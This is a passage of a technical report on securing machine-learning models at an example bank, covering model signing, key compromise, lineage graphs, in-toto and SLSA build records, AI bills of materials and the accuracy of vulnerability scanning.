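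Most of this currently needs other tools. Version 1.1.1 of the program signs only the list of files, though Sigstore plans to let it include details of the model too. The developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that model signatures, statements about training steps and bills of materials can all use the in-toto layout. A bank could therefore store and check them in a similar way even if different programs produced them.

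CoSAI's approach depends on the signer's reputation. People who relied on a false claim can stop trusting the signer who made it. This may work slowly in financial monitoring, where nobody may notice for years that a model is missing launderers. The example bank should therefore repeat the most important tests on its own data, even if the vendor's claims have valid signatures.

### What a valid signature proves

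A valid signature proves that somebody with access to a particular private key signed a list of digests, and that the files matched the list when checked. A certificate also shows which name the certificate authority had linked to that key. Sigstore also provides evidence of when the signing happened.

An examiner usually wants to know something else, such as whether the validation team approved the model. The signature is evidence of approval only if the team alone could use the key and the team signed only models it had approved. The bank has to establish both through its access controls and written procedures.

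CoSAI's paper states that a signature does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. But it also claims that signing makes model producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which goes much too far. A signature on Merrill's threshold, for example, would only have made it easier to prove who was responsible.

A signature also doesn't show that the model is the current version. Suppose the bank used a threshold of 9 last year and signed that version too. An attacker with access to the registry could restore last year's entire folder, including its signature, and every check would pass. To prevent this, the bank's deployment software should check that the model's overall digest matches that of the currently approved version, as well as checking the validation team's signature.

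The signature also covers only the files in the manifest. If the bank keeps its watchlists or the language model's prompt in another folder, it must sign them separately. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, writes that Sigstore's signatures cover model files in storage but not the model's outputs or the origin of its training data. A valid signature on the scoring model therefore does not prove that a given score came from that model. The bank can get closer to such proof by checking the model as it loads, and Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend checking the signature each time somebody uses the model.

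### Stolen keys and withdrawn models

Suppose the example bank finds out in November that somebody copied its signing key in June. It wants to keep trusting the model it signed in March and reject anything the thief signed. But the thief can set a computer's clock back and create a signature dated March. If the bank has only the signatures, it cannot tell which are genuine.

The bank needs evidence of the date from somebody the thief does not control, such as a timestamping service. The bank sends the service a digest of the signature, and the service adds the current time and signs both. If the bank did this in March, it can prove that the signature existed before the theft, because the thief cannot get a March timestamp in June. An entry in a transparency log can serve the same purpose. A bank without either would have to treat every signature from that key as doubtful, compare its models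 with trusted backups, and sign them again with a new key.

A hardware security module makes the key very hard to copy, but an attacker who takes over the server connected to it may still be able to request signatures. Sigstore's short-lived certificates leave no long-lasting key to steal, so an attacker would try to take over the signer's account or build system, as happened to LiteLLM in October. The bank could at least use Sigstore's log to see everything signed during such an attack.

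The bank may need to withdraw a signed model even though the signing key is safe. If it discovers that the model misses a common type of laundering, it can stop using the model, but the signature stays valid. Revoking the key would be a poor solution because it could also invalidate the signatures on good models. The bank should instead keep a list of the digests of withdrawn models and have its deployment software check it.

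### Signatures that must outlast their algorithm

A bank may need to show an examiner who approved a model several years earlier. By then, somebody may have found a weakness in the signature algorithm that lets them work out the bank's private key from its public key. They could then forge the bank's signature on any model, with any date, and the forgery would pass the same check as the bank's real signatures.

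This risk became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency also urged operators of national security systems to switch faster.

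The companies named no algorithms, so the example bank cannot tell whether its signatures are at risk. It still has reason to prepare, because version 1.1.1 of the signing program requires elliptic-curve keys on hardware devices, and the post-quantum standards will replace elliptic-curve algorithms. A cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026) had described that change in July as a "historic transition" already under way.

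The bank can preserve its older signatures if it acts before anyone can forge them. It should check that each old signature is valid and still matches the stored files. It can then use a newer algorithm to sign a statement that includes the old bundle and the result of the check. It should also get a timestamp from a service that uses a newer algorithm. An examiner in 2032 could then see that the original signature existed and passed the check in 2027, before forgery became practical. The bank would need to repeat this before the newer algorithms became unsafe.

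The new statement should say that the bank checked an old signature, not that it approved the model again, because the employee who signs in 2027 may not know why the validation team chose a threshold of 8. The bank should keep the model files, since it would need them to compute new digests if SHA-256 ever became unsafe. An old copy of the checking software may also be useful. Sigstore had to add special support for signatures from an experimental version of its program because people were already using them in production, and later versions recommend re-signing some older formats.

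Newer algorithms can fail too. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack did not affect any system in use. A bank could sign its most important records with two algorithms based on different mathematics and require both signatures to be valid, so that a forger would have to break both algorithms.

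## How is a model's history recorded from data to deployment?

The bank can sign a finished model without knowing where it came from. To trace its origin, the bank needs lineage, the recorded chain of data, code, settings, steps and approvals behind the model. It may already have some of this in its data scientists' experiment-tracking software. However, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) point out in *Atlas* that such tools typically store unauthenticated records. A person who can edit the database may therefore be able to rewrite the history, although digests can make that much harder.

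### A graph of digests

Content addressing means naming an artifact by its digest, so that the name can refer only to those exact bytes. To record lineage, the bank treats each dataset, program and trained model as a node in a graph. The things that went into a node are its parents. The node's name is the digest of its own contents together with its parents' names:

name = H(contents, name of parent 1, …, name of parent k)

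Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The software lists the parents in a fixed order, so the same inputs always give the same name. Each parent's name depends on its own parents in the same way, so the name of the last node in the graph depends on everything before it. This structure is a Merkle graph, and the Merkle tree that Sentry builds from a model's weights is a simple case. The graph cannot contain a loop, because the bank would then have to know a node's name before computing it.

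Suppose an analyst at the example bank closed an alert in February as innocent, and in June the police show that the customer was a money mule. The bank changes the alert's label from 0 to 1 and retrains its alert-scoring model. The table shows a simplified graph that uses invented names and omits the training settings and library versions.

| Node | Parents | Name before | Name after |
|---|---|---|---|
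| Payments | None | 5a90c1de | 5a90c1de |
| Investigator labels | None | e3b71f08 | 94d26ac5 |
| Feature code | None | d02f5e83 | d02f5e83 |
| Training snapshot | Payments, labels | 0c4be697 | b85f13a2 |
| Decision trees | Snapshot, feature code | 6f1d88b3 | 2ea7c940 |
| Calibration | Snapshot, trees | a27e05cc | 71bb3d5f |
| Threshold | Calibration | c9460de1 | 38f2a6b7 |
| Release | Feature code, trees, calibration, threshold | 1b83f7d4 | dd095e6c |

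The payments and the feature code keep their names, so the bank needs only one copy of each. The threshold file still contains the character 8, and its digest still begins 2c624232. But the file's node has a new name because this 8 applies to scores from a different model, so an approval of c9460de1 does not carry over.

Correcting the label does not change the production model, which was trained on the old labels, e3b71f08, and stays in use until the bank deploys the new release. Anyone who compares that name with the name of the current labels can see that the model predates the correction.

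The bank cannot tell from the new name which label changed. To find out, it can arrange the labels in a Merkle tree, with one label at the end of each branch. Software compares the old and new trees from the top and follows whichever branch differs. Each step halves the number of labels left, so the software finds one changed label among a million in about 20 steps. The bank can also prove that a label was in the snapshot by supplying about 20 digests, without sharing the other labels.

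### From bad data to the affected models

CoSAI suggests that auditors who find a faulty model could trace its lineage back to the data or step responsible. An investigation can also start with the data. Suppose the bank learns in September that a contractor spent two weeks in March closing alerts without reading them. The contractor's 3,000 "innocent" labels can't be trusted, and the bank needs to find every model trained on them.

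The names in the graph lead only from a model to its ancestors, because the March labels were named before any model made from them existed. So the bank also needs an index listing what it made from each node. The software looks up the March labels, then looks up each item made directly from them, and continues until it finds nothing new. It might find two training snapshots, three releases of the alert-scoring model, and a trial fraud model that another team built. If the bank stored each score with the digest of the release that produced it, it can then list the transactions to screen again.

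This search misses anything nobody recorded, such as a model that a data scientist trained on a laptop from a copied snapshot. It would also fail if the bank had merged the March labels into one large file and recorded only that file's digest, so each batch needs its own node. Some of the models the search does find may be fine, because a few thousand bad labels among a million may hardly matter. To find out, the bank would have to retrain without those labels and compare the results.

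A monitoring model also influences its own future training data. Its alerts determine which customers the analysts look at, and the analysts' verdicts become the next labels. A faulty release can therefore damage later models even after the bank withdraws it. To make this visible, the bank can record the release that raised the alerts as a parent of the resulting labels. This does not create a loop in the lineage graph, because each release and each batch of labels is a separate node.

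### Required steps and who may sign them

The digests in a lineage graph can all be correct even if somebody invented part of the history, so the bank needs to know who vouches for each step. CoSAI describes a provenance claim as one in which a named party attests that a model came from a particular process and particular inputs.

The in-toto statement that holds a model's signed file list can also hold such a claim, and its predicate type field identifies the kind of claim. The in-toto project maintains predicate types for common uses and accepts proposals for new ones, so banks could propose a shared format for model approvals.

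Signed statements about the steps that happened don't reveal that somebody skipped one. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, address this with a layout, a signed file that lists the steps that must occur and the keys that may sign for each. Whoever performs a step, whether a person or a machine, signs a record of the files that went in and the files that came out. The example bank's layout might look like this:

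| Step | Who may sign | Goes in | Comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | The data team's export job | Payments, labels | Training snapshot |
| Train | The build server | Snapshot, feature code | Trees, calibration |
| Set threshold | The compliance team | Calibrated test scores | Threshold |
| Validate | The validation team | All four model files | Signed test report |
| Release | The release server | Model files, test report | Release |

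The layout also contains rules for matching files between steps. In the in-toto *Layout Creation Example*, the archive that a user unpacks must match the one the packaging step produced. The bank could likewise require the trees in the release to match those the validation team tested.

Before installing a release, the deployment software confirms that the right person signed the layout and that it has not expired. It then checks that the right keys signed every step and that the files match from one step to the next. It can also run inspections, such as a search for extra files.

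Matching the files matters because an attacker can tamper with them between two secure steps. Torres-Arias and colleagues describe an attack on Linux Mint, an operating system, in which hackers sent users to an altered disk image even though every package in the genuine image was signed. They also analyzed past attacks on ordinary software and estimate that three real deployments of in-toto could have addressed between 83 and 100 percent of them. This estimate comes from in-toto's own designers and does not cover machine learning.

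Anyone who has the key that signs the layout can also remove the validation step from it. Torres-Arias and colleagues assume that no attacker has this key. The example bank should at least keep it from the developers whose work the layout controls.

The bank does not know the right steps for the name-matching model. According to the in-toto documentation, a layout can leave part of the chain to a third party, which defines its own steps in a sublayout. The vendor could then show that it followed its own process, but not that the process was good. Many suppliers will have no such records. CoSAI recommends that firms still check whatever is available, which for some models may be only a signature on the files.

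These methods suit a bank that already has an automated process for training models. The *in-toto security self-assessment*, from the cloud software industry foundation CNCF, notes that in-toto's guarantees depend heavily on the practices of whoever deploys it. If the bank's data scientists still train models by hand on their own computers, the bank should probably fix that first.

### Levels of trust in the build record

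A layout can require a signed record from the build server, but the record is only as reliable as the server. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification, grades this reliability. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | What it requires | Tampering it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | A record of how the build happened, possibly unsigned or incomplete | None, though it helps to catch mistakes |
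| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Changes after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Changes during the build |

The example bank could treat training as a build. At level 2, a data scientist's training script might be able to reach the platform's signing key and forge a record of training on approved data. Level 3 requires the platform to keep the key out of the script's reach, so a forger would need a flaw in the platform itself.

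Even a level 3 record can be accurate but of little help. For example, an accurate record of LiteLLM's malicious October release would have named the official source and process.

In November 2025, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of its specification, which addresses part of this problem with a new track for source code. Level 2 of the track concerns the history of the code, and level 3 requires SLSA users to enforce technical controls continuously. In an example from SLSA (2025), a signed statement certifies that one exact version of a program met level 3, with controls such as mandatory code review and a tamper-resistant history. If the example bank kept its threshold file and language-model prompt under the same controls, nobody could change either without a second person's review. An attacker with full control of the repository might still be able to turn the controls off.

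SLSA's source and build tracks do not cover investigators' labels, which a bank would usually keep in a case-management database. A high SLSA level for the training job is therefore not evidence that the labels are right.

### Validation as a signed step

SLSA also defines a verification summary, in which a verifier signs a statement that an artifact met a particular SLSA level. People who use the artifact can rely on that statement without seeing all the evidence behind it.

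The example bank's validation team could sign a similar statement about the scoring model. It would include:

- the digest of the release;
- the digests of the test data and the validation policy;
- the test results, with any limits on how the bank may use the model;
- an expiry date.

The deployment software would install the release only if the statement carried the validation team's signature, named that exact release and had not expired. After the bank corrected the mule's label and retrained, the old approval would not match the new model, so the software would block it until the team had tested it.

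Koch (2026) argues in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that an approval should also apply to one exact version of the policy, and that software should check the approval again immediately before deployment. Suppose the team approves a release on Monday under a policy that requires the model to catch 80 percent of known mules. If the bank raises the minimum to 85 percent on Tuesday, the approval is out of date, even though the signature is still genuine.

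Koch would also limit what each kind of evidence can establish. A passing automated test could not count as human approval, and one passing result could not cancel a failure on the same point. Koch's paper proposes a design and tests it only on prepared scenarios, so there is no evidence yet of how well the design works in production.

Requiring validators to approve every change could weaken monitoring. Sanctions lists can change at short notice, and the bank would not match newly listed names while it waited for approval. The layout could instead let the sanctions team sign list updates, with an automatic check that rejects a list that has suddenly shrunk by half. For urgent fixes to the model, the bank could use what Koch calls exceptions, which each cover one exact change for a limited time.

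Signing a step also has limits that software cannot remove. Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence* that a signed statement may leave out relevant facts. For example, a team could run five tests and sign only the best result. The bank can make this harder by having the test system sign and log every run, including failures. A separate signing key also does not make validators independent if they report to the head of model development.

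### Atlas

Atlas, the framework by Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel, uses hardware to make these records harder to falsify. They designed it for cases where one organization makes a model on another's computers. It has seven requirements:

| Requirement | At the example bank |
|---|---|
| Verifiers can detect changes to artifacts | An altered label file no longer matches its digest |
| Every transformation leaves a signed record | So do exporting, training and calibrating |
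| Verifiers can check the lineage | A missing or reordered step is visible |
| The systems run in isolation | A cloud provider's staff cannot interfere with training |
| Participants control disclosure | The vendor decides who can see its training data |
| It works with any pipeline | The same tools serve all three models |
| It is efficient | Ordinary hardware is enough |

A program that runs alongside the training pipeline computes the digest of every input and sends it to a verification service to be checked. Training then runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. When training ends, the program signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the system with a key generated in the protected environment. This record also contains the digests of the inputs' own records, which links the records into a Merkle graph.

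A transparency log stores the signed records and the expected digests of approved artifacts. The verification service first checks signatures and digests against the log, then checks that the recorded operations ran as expected, and finally traces the lineage as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype using Intel's protected environment and an extended version of Sigstore's log. Its records use C2PA, a format best known for showing where photographs and videos came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes how to use the format for datasets and models.

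The researchers tested the prototype while fine-tuning two kinds of language model, BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results. It added less than 8 percent to training time in every test, or less than 48 minutes on a ten-hour run, mainly because of creating the records. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. The researchers call these results preliminary and give no detailed timings. They did not test a gradient-boosted model, which may train in minutes. The fixed time needed to set up the protected environment could matter more for such a model.

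The design treats cloud providers, model hubs and model makers as possible attackers. It assumes that the log, the verifiers and the model's users are trustworthy, that the hardware has no known flaws, and that everyone manages their keys properly. It does not cover physical attacks on the hardware or attempts to extract secrets by measuring signals such as timing. Support for graphics processors was incomplete when the paper was written.

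If the example bank ran both the log and the verification service, an examiner would have to assume that the bank was honest. Having an outside operator run the log would help. But the hardware cannot detect whether the original data were good. The contractor's 3,000 worthless labels would enter Atlas with correct digests, and the final record would still be valid.

### A proposed internet standard

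Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a common format for the whole chain. It has five signed records, each containing the digest of the one before:

1. The training data, summarized by the top digest of a Merkle tree.
2. The model's weights.
3. A compressed version of the weights, if there is one, with the errors that compression introduced in each layer.
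4. The deployment, including the key that will sign the model's outputs.
5. Each output.

The example bank might find the compression record useful because people often share open-weight language models in compressed form. The record would link the file the bank downloaded to the original model, and an unusually large error in one layer might be a sign of tampering.

The proposal is an individual draft, not a standard. One author at a London company submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force on 31 March 2026. Such drafts last at most six months, and this one was due to expire on 2 October. No later version appears to have replaced it, so a bank should treat it as a source of ideas and not ask a vendor to comply with it.

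It also fits the scoring model poorly because its record for the weights has no place for feature code, a threshold or a validator's approval. In Sharif's example of a training-data record, the statements that the developer has licensed all the data and that screening found no poisoned documents are only the signer's claims. The weights record contains the digest of the training-data record, but this does not prove that the weights came from those data. A dishonest developer could train on other data and still produce a chain in which every digest matches.

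### When nobody can repeat the training exactly

The best check on such a developer is to retrain the model. If a second team uses the recorded data, code and settings and gets a file with the same digest, the record contains everything needed to make that model. An in-toto layout can require several parties to perform a step and a minimum number of them to agree on the result. Under SLSA, a later rebuild can also be used to produce the signed record for level 2.

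This may be feasible for the bank's gradient-boosted trees. The bank should keep the data, software versions, settings and random starting value. It should probably also use the same type of processor and the same number of parallel processes, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Processes that finish in a different order can therefore produce slightly different totals. The difference might change only the last digit of a few scores, but that is enough to change the digest.

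The problem is much worse for a large neural network. Training adjusts billions of weights over many thousands of steps, and each step starts from the results of the one before, so small differences can grow. Developers can make training repeatable on fixed hardware, usually with some loss of speed, but an outsider is unlikely to have the same hardware, the data or the money to repeat it. The lineage of the example bank's language model starts with a downloaded file whose history is unknown.

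A lineage record is still useful in these cases as a statement from whoever ran the training. It can establish which file the bank downloaded, when it did so, and what it did to the file afterwards. For the vendor's model, it can establish what the vendor claimed at the time, and the vendor cannot quietly change that claim later. A system like Atlas adds evidence from the hardware, which is harder to fake.

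If the bank has the data but cannot reproduce a model exactly, it can train several new copies with different random seeds and check whether the deployed model behaves like them, for example by comparing how many customers each one flags. A large difference would deserve investigation, but a small one is only weak evidence that the model was not tampered with. A change that protected only a few launderers would hardly affect the totals, and Sharif's chain would not reveal it either.

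### Confidentiality and deletion

Detailed lineage can expose the customers whose data it covers. In Sharif's draft, the developer computes a plain SHA-256 digest of each training record. An attacker can then guess short, predictable records, as with the bank's threshold file. An ordinary laptop can compute the digests of all 100 million eight-digit account numbers in a minute or so. If each record contains an account number and a label of 0 or 1, there are 200 million combinations to try. A match would reveal both the customer and whether the bank suspects them.

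A proof that one record belongs to the Merkle tree includes the digest of the record next to it. An auditor who asked about one customer could therefore work out another customer's label, even if the list of digests is kept secret.

One solution is a keyed digest, which the bank computes from the record and a secret key. HMAC is the standard method. Without the key, nobody can test a guess about a customer. The same record and key give the same digest, so the bank can still find the record in different snapshots. But to let an auditor check one record, the bank would have to share the key, and the auditor could then test guesses about every customer.

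A commitment avoids this by using a different long random value for each record:

commitment = H(random value, record)

The bank puts the commitment in the lineage graph and stores the random value separately. To prove what one record contained, the bank gives the auditor that record and its random value, and the auditor recomputes the digest. The other records stay hidden. The bank cannot later substitute a different record, because it would have to find another input with the same digest. But two copies of the same record have unrelated commitments, so the bank needs a private index to find a customer's records.

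Commitments also make deletion easier. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, except while another law requires a firm to keep them. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to keep many records for years, so a bank may have to delete a customer's data long after training a model on them. A transparency log is meant to be permanent, so a plain digest of an account number stays in it after the bank deletes the original record, and anyone can still find the number by guessing. If the log contains a commitment instead, the bank can delete the record and every copy of the random value. Nobody can then connect the string left in the log to the customer by guessing, and the rest of the tree still passes its checks. The bank's lawyers would have to decide whether that string counts as personal data.

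After deleting the record, the bank can no longer rebuild the exact training snapshot, so it cannot repeat the training to check the model's history. If it later suspects that somebody tampered with the deleted label, it can show that a record existed but not what the record contained. The deleted data may also still influence the model. The bank can use the index to find every model trained on the customer's record, but it should do so before deleting the entries that link the record to those models.

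Labels that mark suspicious activity need tighter access controls than ordinary personal data. American law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and Britain has a similar offence, known as tipping off. The structure of the lineage can reveal confidential information even when commitments hide the labels. Someone who knows a customer's position in the tree could see when the bank changed that customer's label. The size of a batch of confirmed cases could reveal how many reports the bank is preparing.

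The bank can put the records in a random order and give each person or system only what it needs. The deployment software needs the release's digest and the signed approval, neither of which contains labels. A validator may need the training snapshot but not the investigators' case notes. The vendor and the company that hosts the log don't need to see the bank's labels.

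## What belongs in a bill of materials for a learned component, and how reliable is it?

The example bank can use its lineage graph to see how it made a model. A bill of materials lists what the finished system contains, so the bank can search it when somebody finds a fault in a component. An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) is designed mainly for libraries. A typical entry gives a library's name, version, producer, licence and digest, and lists the other libraries it needs. It also gives an identifier, such as pkg:pypi/setuptools@77.0.3 for one version of a common Python package, that software can look up in databases of known flaws.

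An SBOM of this kind reveals much less about a learned component. When the bank corrected the money mule's label and retrained its alert-scoring model, the decision trees changed, and some customers' scores probably did too. But both releases use the same libraries, so their SBOMs could be identical apart from the release number and date.

### The general minimum elements

The main international guidance on ordinary SBOMs is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued it in July with 17 partner organizations, most of them outside the United States. It replaces an American list from 2021 that had seven data fields, and it has 17:

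- **Nine fields about the document:** its author, the author's signature, its version and date, the name and version of its format, the name and version of the tool that made it, and the stage of development at which the tool ran.
- **Eight fields about each component:** its name, version, producer, licence and identifiers, its digest and the algorithm behind the digest, and its dependencies.

The guidance also recommends creating a new SBOM for every release and listing indirect dependencies at every level. If a field is empty, the SBOM's author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

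An SBOM may leave out files that contain no code, though it may include configuration files that matter for security. The bank could therefore probably omit its decision trees and its one-character threshold file and still follow the guidance. CISA applies the 17 fields to AI software but adds no fields specific to AI, and refers readers to separate guidance from the G7 countries.

### The G7 elements for AI

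In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", which this discussion calls an AI-BOM. The guidance is voluntary and adds to the general list, so a bank that follows it needs both. It has 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | At the example bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The document itself, and how components relate | Who made the list, when and with what tool |
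| System | 9 | The system's parts, producer, data flows and intended use | How payments reach the scoring model and scores reach analysts |
| Models | 13 | Identity, digest, architecture, training method, limitations and licence | One set of entries for each of the three models |
| Datasets | 10 | Identity, digest, origin, statistics, sensitivity and licence | The training snapshot and investigator labels |
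| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | The container image and the servers |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contacts and known flaws | Access rules for the model registry |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics and operational performance | Resistance to manipulation, uptime and delay |

The dataset cluster suits the scoring model well. It covers how people labelled the data, so the bank could record that a contractor closed 3,000 of the alerts. But the bank should protect the statistics as carefully as the labels.

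The list has no separate element for other important facts, such as the alert threshold, the calibration file, the language model's prompt and the validation team's approval. The bank could list the files under "system components", which is broad enough to hold almost anything. The examples of operational performance include uptime and latency, but not the share of launderers that a model catches. Cybersecurity agencies wrote the list, so this is understandable, but a bank should add its own fields.

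### CycloneDX and SPDX

The two formats in wide use are CycloneDX, from the security organization OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. The CycloneDX extension for machine learning is called an ML-BOM. SPDX 3 has profiles for different purposes, including one for AI and one for datasets.

| Subject | CycloneDX ML-BOM | SPDX 3 AI and Dataset profiles |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A component with an attached model card, a structured description of the model | An AI package with its own fields |
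| Training data | An entry in the model card, or a separate data component | A separate dataset package, with a "trained on" link from the model |
| Test results | Metrics, with optional confidence intervals and results for subgroups | Metrics, with the decision threshold used to compute them |
| Limits | Technical limitations, trade-offs, ethical and fairness considerations | Limitations, safety risk and explainability |
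| Data quality | Contents, sensitivity and who is responsible for the data | Collection, preparation, noise, known bias and sensitivity |

SPDX has a small advantage for the scoring model because it includes a field for the decision threshold. However, that field records the threshold used in a test, which may differ from the one used in production. CycloneDX could store the production threshold as a custom property, but another organization's software might not be able to interpret that property.

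The choice between CycloneDX and SPDX probably depends more on the bank's other software. *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?* (Bisi, 2026) recommends CycloneDX for organizations that use Dependency-Track, a free program for searching SBOMs, and SPDX for those mainly concerned with licences. If its suppliers use both formats, the bank will need to convert some files and check that no fields are lost.

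### An AI-BOM for the example bank

A real AI-BOM is a long file for software to read. The table below is a short version for the bank's three models, with invented details.

| Entry | Alert-scoring model | Name-matching model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | **Bank knows:** its own data scientists | **Bank knows:** the vendor | **Bank knows:** the publisher |
| Version | **Bank knows:** release dd095e6c | **Bank knows:** 4.2, and the digest of the container image | **Bank knows:** the exact revision, and the digest of the weights |
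| Type | **Bank knows:** gradient-boosted trees | **Only the vendor knows** | **Bank knows:** a transformer with 8 billion weights |
| Training data | **Bank knows:** snapshot b85f13a2 | **Only the vendor knows** | **Only the publisher knows** |
| Labelling instructions | **Nobody recorded** those from before 2024 | **Nobody recorded** them | **Only the publisher knows** |
| Libraries | **Bank knows:** 41 packages | **Only the vendor knows** | **Bank knows:** 163 packages |
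| Settings | **Bank knows:** threshold of 8 | **Bank knows:** minimum match of 85 percent | **Bank knows:** the digest of the prompt |
| Results on the bank's data | **Bank knows:** validation report | **Bank knows:** yearly test on old matches | **Nobody recorded** any |

When a fact is missing, the bank cannot tell whether the vendor is withholding it or never recorded it. CISA's distinction between withheld and unknown information is useful because the bank's options differ. The bank can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement if the vendor withholds its list of libraries, but if the vendor never recorded its labelling instructions, a better contract can only help with future versions.

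The last row shows that the bank put the language model into use without recording a test on its own cases. The bank can fill this gap itself. Next week, an analyst could compare a sample of the model's summaries with the underlying transactions.

### Declared, inferred and observed entries

Entries in a bill of materials can look equally certain even though the evidence behind them is very different. A declared entry is something somebody stated; for example, the language model's publisher might declare that it trained only on licensed text. An inferred entry is something a tool worked out from indirect evidence, such as a file name. An observed entry comes from examining the system itself, for example by computing the digest of the weights a server has loaded.

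Inference can get even a package name wrong. Python code refers to the image-processing package opencv-python as "cv2", so a tool that reads the code may record a package that does not exist or miss the real one. Observation is more reliable, but some facts cannot be observed. For example, the bank can observe the language model's weights but cannot read a list of training documents from them.

Koch describes kBs-aibom, a tool that makes AI-BOMs for running systems. It marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved and notes where the evidence is. The example bank could add a similar label to each entry. An examiner would then see that the language model's digest was observed, while the information about its training data is only the publisher's claim.

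### When a library advisory arrives

Suppose that one morning the bank receives a security advisory about TreeFast, an invented gradient-boosting library. In versions 3.0 to 3.4, a function called read_binary can run an attacker's code if it opens a specially made model file. The bank might respond as follows:

1. **Search the inventory.** The alert-scoring model and another team's trial fraud model both list TreeFast 3.2. The language model does not list it.
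2. **Check what is running.** The bank compares the digests of the images on its servers with those in the bills of materials. If they differ, the bill may describe an older release.
3. **Look for the function.** The scoring service reads its trees from a JSON file and never calls read_binary. The fraud model's service does call it. So does a script on the build server, which compares new models with old ones stored in TreeFast's binary format.
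4. **Find out who could supply a malicious file.** The build server accepts files only from the model registry, which few people can change. The fraud service reads from a shared folder that 200 employees can write to, so the bank fixes it first.
5. **Ask the vendor.** The bank has no list of libraries for the name-matching model and cannot answer the question itself.

The inventory alone would have missed the build server, because TreeFast is installed there separately from any release. The bank therefore needs a bill of materials for the machines that train its models as well as for the models.

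Upgrading TreeFast also creates a new release. The new version might round numbers differently and move a few customers across the threshold. Before deploying it, the bank should score last month's transactions with both versions and compare the alerts.

### Exploitability statements

The vendor can answer the bank's question with a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement. The statement's main fields are the product, the vulnerability and the vulnerability's status in that product, according to *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025). The usual statuses are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". A vendor that chooses "not affected" should give a reason, for example that its product contains the library but never runs the faulty function.

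Banks need a way to set priorities because researchers report new flaws every day and attackers exploit only a small share of them. A bank that treated every advisory as an emergency would waste most of its effort and might delay urgent repairs.

Matching an SBOM against a database of known flaws also produces many false alarms. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) manually checked 113 warnings about 16 open-source projects and confirmed only nine. In one project, a scanner reported ten flaws, mostly involving web attacks, in a large Ruby library, but the project never used the parts of the library that contained them.

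Checking which functions each project called reduced the 113 warnings to 42 without dropping any of the nine real ones. Sixteen projects is a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge they may have missed some ways to exploit a flaw. Still, they judged 104 of the 113 warnings to be false alarms, which is a serious problem even if they misjudged several.

The bank would struggle to automate this check for its Python code, because most advisories do not name the faulty functions in machine-readable form. The database for the Go programming language does name them, and Zhou and colleagues automatically cut 121 warnings to 31 for Go code. Their method does not cover code that a program loads while running. That matters for machine learning, because a pickle file can call functions that appear nowhere in the bank's own code.

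A VEX statement is only a format for reporting the result of such a check. If the vendor did the check badly, the bank receives a wrong answer. The bank should at least ask whether the vendor traced the function calls or only read the advisory.

Language models may eventually do some of this work. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents judge whether a flaw is exploitable, using 75 expert-labelled cases. It gives the agents a project's source code and configuration, which cannot fully show how a particular customer has set up the software. In the TreeFast example, the fraud model was most at risk because 200 people could write to a folder, which the code alone would not show.

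### How accurate are SBOMs?

The bank's search for TreeFast works only if the SBOMs are right. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, tested this by installing 200 open-source Python projects and recording every package that arrived. They then compared these packages with the lists from four popular tools:

| Tool | Share of real packages it found | Share of its entries that were real | Correct versions among the packages found |
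|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 20.3% | 27.4% |

In Python projects, even the best tool missed about a third of the packages, and more than half of its entries were wrong. Tools did better in other languages. Microsoft's found 98.4 percent of the packages in Java projects, and GitHub's found 86.7 percent in JavaScript projects. These higher rates are less encouraging for the example bank because data scientists mostly work in Python.

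Developers' habits partly explain Python's poor results. Many projects ask for a package without specifying a version, so a tool that reads the request has no version to record. This accounted for 62 percent of the missing versions that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined. A missing version leads to extra warnings later. When they searched a database for setuptools 77.0.3, they found two known flaws, but when they left out the version, they found six.

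Tools may also wrongly list packages that a project requests but never uses, or packages that it needs only for testing, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026). A bank searching such a list could spend a day investigating a library that was never on its production servers.

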